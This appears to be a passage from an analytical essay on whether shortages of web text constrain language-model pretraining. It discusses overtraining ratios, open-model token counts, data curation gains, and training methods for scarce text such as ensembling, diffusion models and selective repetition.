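All these estimates leave out overtraining. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) states that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio calls for, partly because a small model needs less compute to write the practice answers for reinforcement learning.

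At 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP would process about 180T tokens and produce a model with only 90 billion active parameters. No lab could do that on the public web without repeating text. At ten times the ratio, the run would process about 58T tokens and the model would have 290 billion active parameters. Whether the models of 2026 were short of text therefore depends more on how small their developers wanted them to be than on how much compute they used. As with earlier models, developers short of text would train a larger model with the same compute.

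Labs may also continue to pretrain a model on more text after its first release. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this, so that later versions have seen more text than the lowest-loss ratio implies. Several releases could then share one growing total of tokens, and the FLOP of any single release would be a poor measure of how much text the lab had used.

### What the open models used

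Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have disclosed token counts consistent with Anthropic's figures. Arcee trained Trinity Large, released in 2026, on 17T tokens, less than half of the 36T that Alibaba used for Qwen3 a year earlier and no more than it used for Qwen2.5 in 2024. Arcee is a small company, so this doesn't establish a trend, but it means a developer could build a competitive large model in 2026 with no more text than labs had used two years before.

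Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, or around half of what GPT-3 took. That gives a rough estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP for V4 Pro, more than twice DeepSeek-V3's total but less than half of GPT-4's. At Nesov's earlier sparse ratios, a run of that size needs 13T to 18T tokens, and V3 had already processed 14.8T in 2024.

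Magic's result also reduces the text needed for a given loss. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, tokens scale with the square root of FLOP, so a fiftyfold cut in FLOP means about seven times fewer tokens. Magic measured loss on private code, research papers and mathematics that the models had not been trained on. On the code, its run of about 10^23 FLOP reached 0.202 bits per byte, the same as V4 Pro, and a run with ten times the FLOP reached 0.194, better than any of the open models it compared. Magic may have improved its data as well as its methods, so the saving in tokens could be larger or smaller than the square-root rule implies.

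A lab can use such gains to reach the same loss with a smaller run, which needs less text, or to get a better model from a run of the same size and the same amount of text. The amount of text a run needs depends on the FLOP it actually uses, so better algorithms let labs improve models without using more text. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic's 2026 models are an example.

### Better data as well as more data

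Better data has reduced the compute needed for pretraining more than better training recipes have, at least in small runs. Patel (the podcaster who interviewed Amodei) and Han took the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the better datasets of 2025 cut the FLOP needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and the better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

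The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public datasets were far larger, and their makers used classifiers trained to pick the pages that would most improve a model. Most of that gain therefore came from choosing text well, which a lab can keep doing even if the web hardly grows.

But Patel and Han note that curation can improve a fixed collection of text only up to a point, so the main source of pretraining progress could stall if synthetic data adds little. They say they have no particular reason to expect that. They also suspect, in line with what Mohri and colleagues found, that strict filtering helps large models less and can even hurt them. Their models used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the factor of 12 is weak evidence of how much a leading lab would gain from better text.

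### Training methods for scarce text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train models with plenty of compute and very little text, the opposite of the problem labs faced in 2023. They used only 100 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With weight decay about 30 times the usual strength, the models no longer overfit, and larger ones kept improving.

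They gained more by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model makes different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. They estimated that all these methods together could match their baseline's loss with about a fifth of the text. Running several models for every answer would take a lot of computation, so they trained a single model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the average. It kept 83 per cent of the benefit from averaging.

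If a fivefold gain held for large runs, a lab with 40T tokens could train as if it had 200T, enough for a dense run of 4×10^27 FLOP. But the experiments used 1/150,000 as much text as Llama 3, so the prediction that the gain persists with more data is an extrapolation. The method also suits only a lab with spare chips, because training several models and then one that imitates them takes several times the compute of training one.

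Another approach is to change what a model learns to do with each page. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so a repeated page is partly a new exercise. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes. It overtook a next-token model trained with matching settings. The diffusion models generally pulled ahead only after many passes over limited text.

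They also trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on a billion distinct tokens. It scored above 33 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25, and above 56 per cent on HellaSwag. These scores are good for so little text, though poor for a product. Ten billion tokens is 1/1,500 the size of Llama 3's dataset, and a lab with enough compute for only a few passes over its text would gain little by switching to diffusion.

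A simpler method is to repeat good text more often than bad text. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov points to a test by Muennighoff and colleagues in which training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it. Nesov concludes that a lab should choose separately how many times to train on each piece of text. Microsoft did roughly this for Phi-4, and the leak suggests OpenAI did too for GPT-4.

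### What expecting a shortage could have changed

A forecast of a shortage in 2028 could affect decisions in 2023 without making any run smaller. The clearest sign of such an effect is in research. Muennighoff and colleagues cited Epoch AI's forecast in their 2023 study of training on repeated text, and Kim and colleagues said they studied tiny datasets because compute was growing faster than web text. Work like this takes very few chips. Deals with publishers cost more, but labs had reason to sign them whether or not they feared running out of text.

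Patel and Han's results suggest that the labs would have worked hard on data even with unlimited text. If choosing better text saved more compute than improving the model did, they would still have assigned many researchers to it.

A lab that expected text to run out might also have spent less on the skills and hardware for giant runs, since it would expect to use them only once or twice. That would have made later runs smaller, and it is the most plausible way for a forecast to have limited scale before the shortage itself did. OpenAI's hardware plans don't fit this well. By Nesov's estimate, the Abilene site would cost $22 billion to $28 billion and could do a pretraining run more than ten times the size of any in 2024. The same chips can be used for reinforcement learning and serving customers, so the plans don't prove that OpenAI expected enough text for such a run. But OpenAI kept buying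 compute, whatever shortage it may have expected.

OpenAI also doesn't seem to have stopped trying to make pretraining larger. According to gw, it spent two years trying and failing to do so, which doesn't show that it had decided there wasn't enough text. According to Nesov, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next larger model until January 2027 as one of several voluntary steps to slow AI development.
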